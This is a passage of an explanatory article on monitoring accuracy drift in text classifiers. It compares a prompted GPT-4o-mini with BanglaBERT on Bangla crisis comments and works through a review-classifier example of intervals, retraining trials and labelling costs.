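When events change faster than people can label new text, a prompted model may be a better option. In the study of Bangla comments, GPT-4o-mini reached 76.0% accuracy with seven examples in the prompt, while BanglaBERT reached 74.7% after training on about 140,000 labelled comments from all phases of the crisis. GPT-4o-mini's training data end in October 2023, so they contain nothing about the uprising. Alim and colleagues don't report its accuracy for each phase, so its accuracy may still have varied over time. A company would also have to pay for every text the model labels.

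### When to label, retrain or wait

The company should set its largest acceptable drop in advance and compare it with the 90% interval for the change in accuracy:

| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| The interval rules out a drop larger than the limit | Leave the classifier alone and keep sampling |
| The interval includes drops on both sides of the limit | Label more texts from the same months |
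| The whole interval is beyond the limit | Train a trial classifier on newer labels and compare both on the same texts |
| The trial classifier is clearly better | Replace the old one if the gain is worth the cost |
| The trial classifier is no better | Try a stronger model, or have staff check uncertain texts |
| Only a signal without labels has changed | Label a sample of the unusual texts before doing anything else |

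A classifier with stable accuracy may still do worse than one trained on newer labels, so testing a retrained version once a year is sensible even if accuracy has not dropped. If accuracy drops suddenly during a news event, the company should check whether it recovers before retraining permanently, because labels from those weeks may soon be out of date.

For example, a company might classify 100,000 reviews a month and accept a drop in accuracy of at most 2 points. Its classifier labelled 85.0% of 5,000 reviews correctly at launch and 82.5% of a sample of 1,200 six months later. The 90% interval for the change runs from −4.5 to −0.5 points, so the true drop could be above or below the 2-point limit.

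Annotators therefore label another 3,800 random reviews from the same six months. Accuracy on all 5,000 is 81.5%, and the interval now runs from −4.7 to −2.3 points. The drop is too large, but the newer reviews might just be harder, in which case new labels wouldn't help.

To find out, the company trains a trial classifier on the old labels plus 3,500 of the new ones, and runs both classifiers on the remaining 1,500 reviews. The trial classifier gets 100 reviews right that the old one gets wrong, and gets 50 wrong that the old one gets right. The gain in accuracy is (100 − 50) / 1,500 = 3.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 4.9.

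At 100,000 reviews a month, that means about 3,300 fewer mistakes. If each mistake costs 50 cents to correct, the company saves $1,650 a month. At 40 cents each, the 5,000 new labels cost $2,000, so they pay for themselves in less than two months, or less than three if the true gain is only 1.7 points. The company should switch to the new classifier and keep the 1,500 test reviews out of its training data so they can serve as the baseline for the next round of monitoring.
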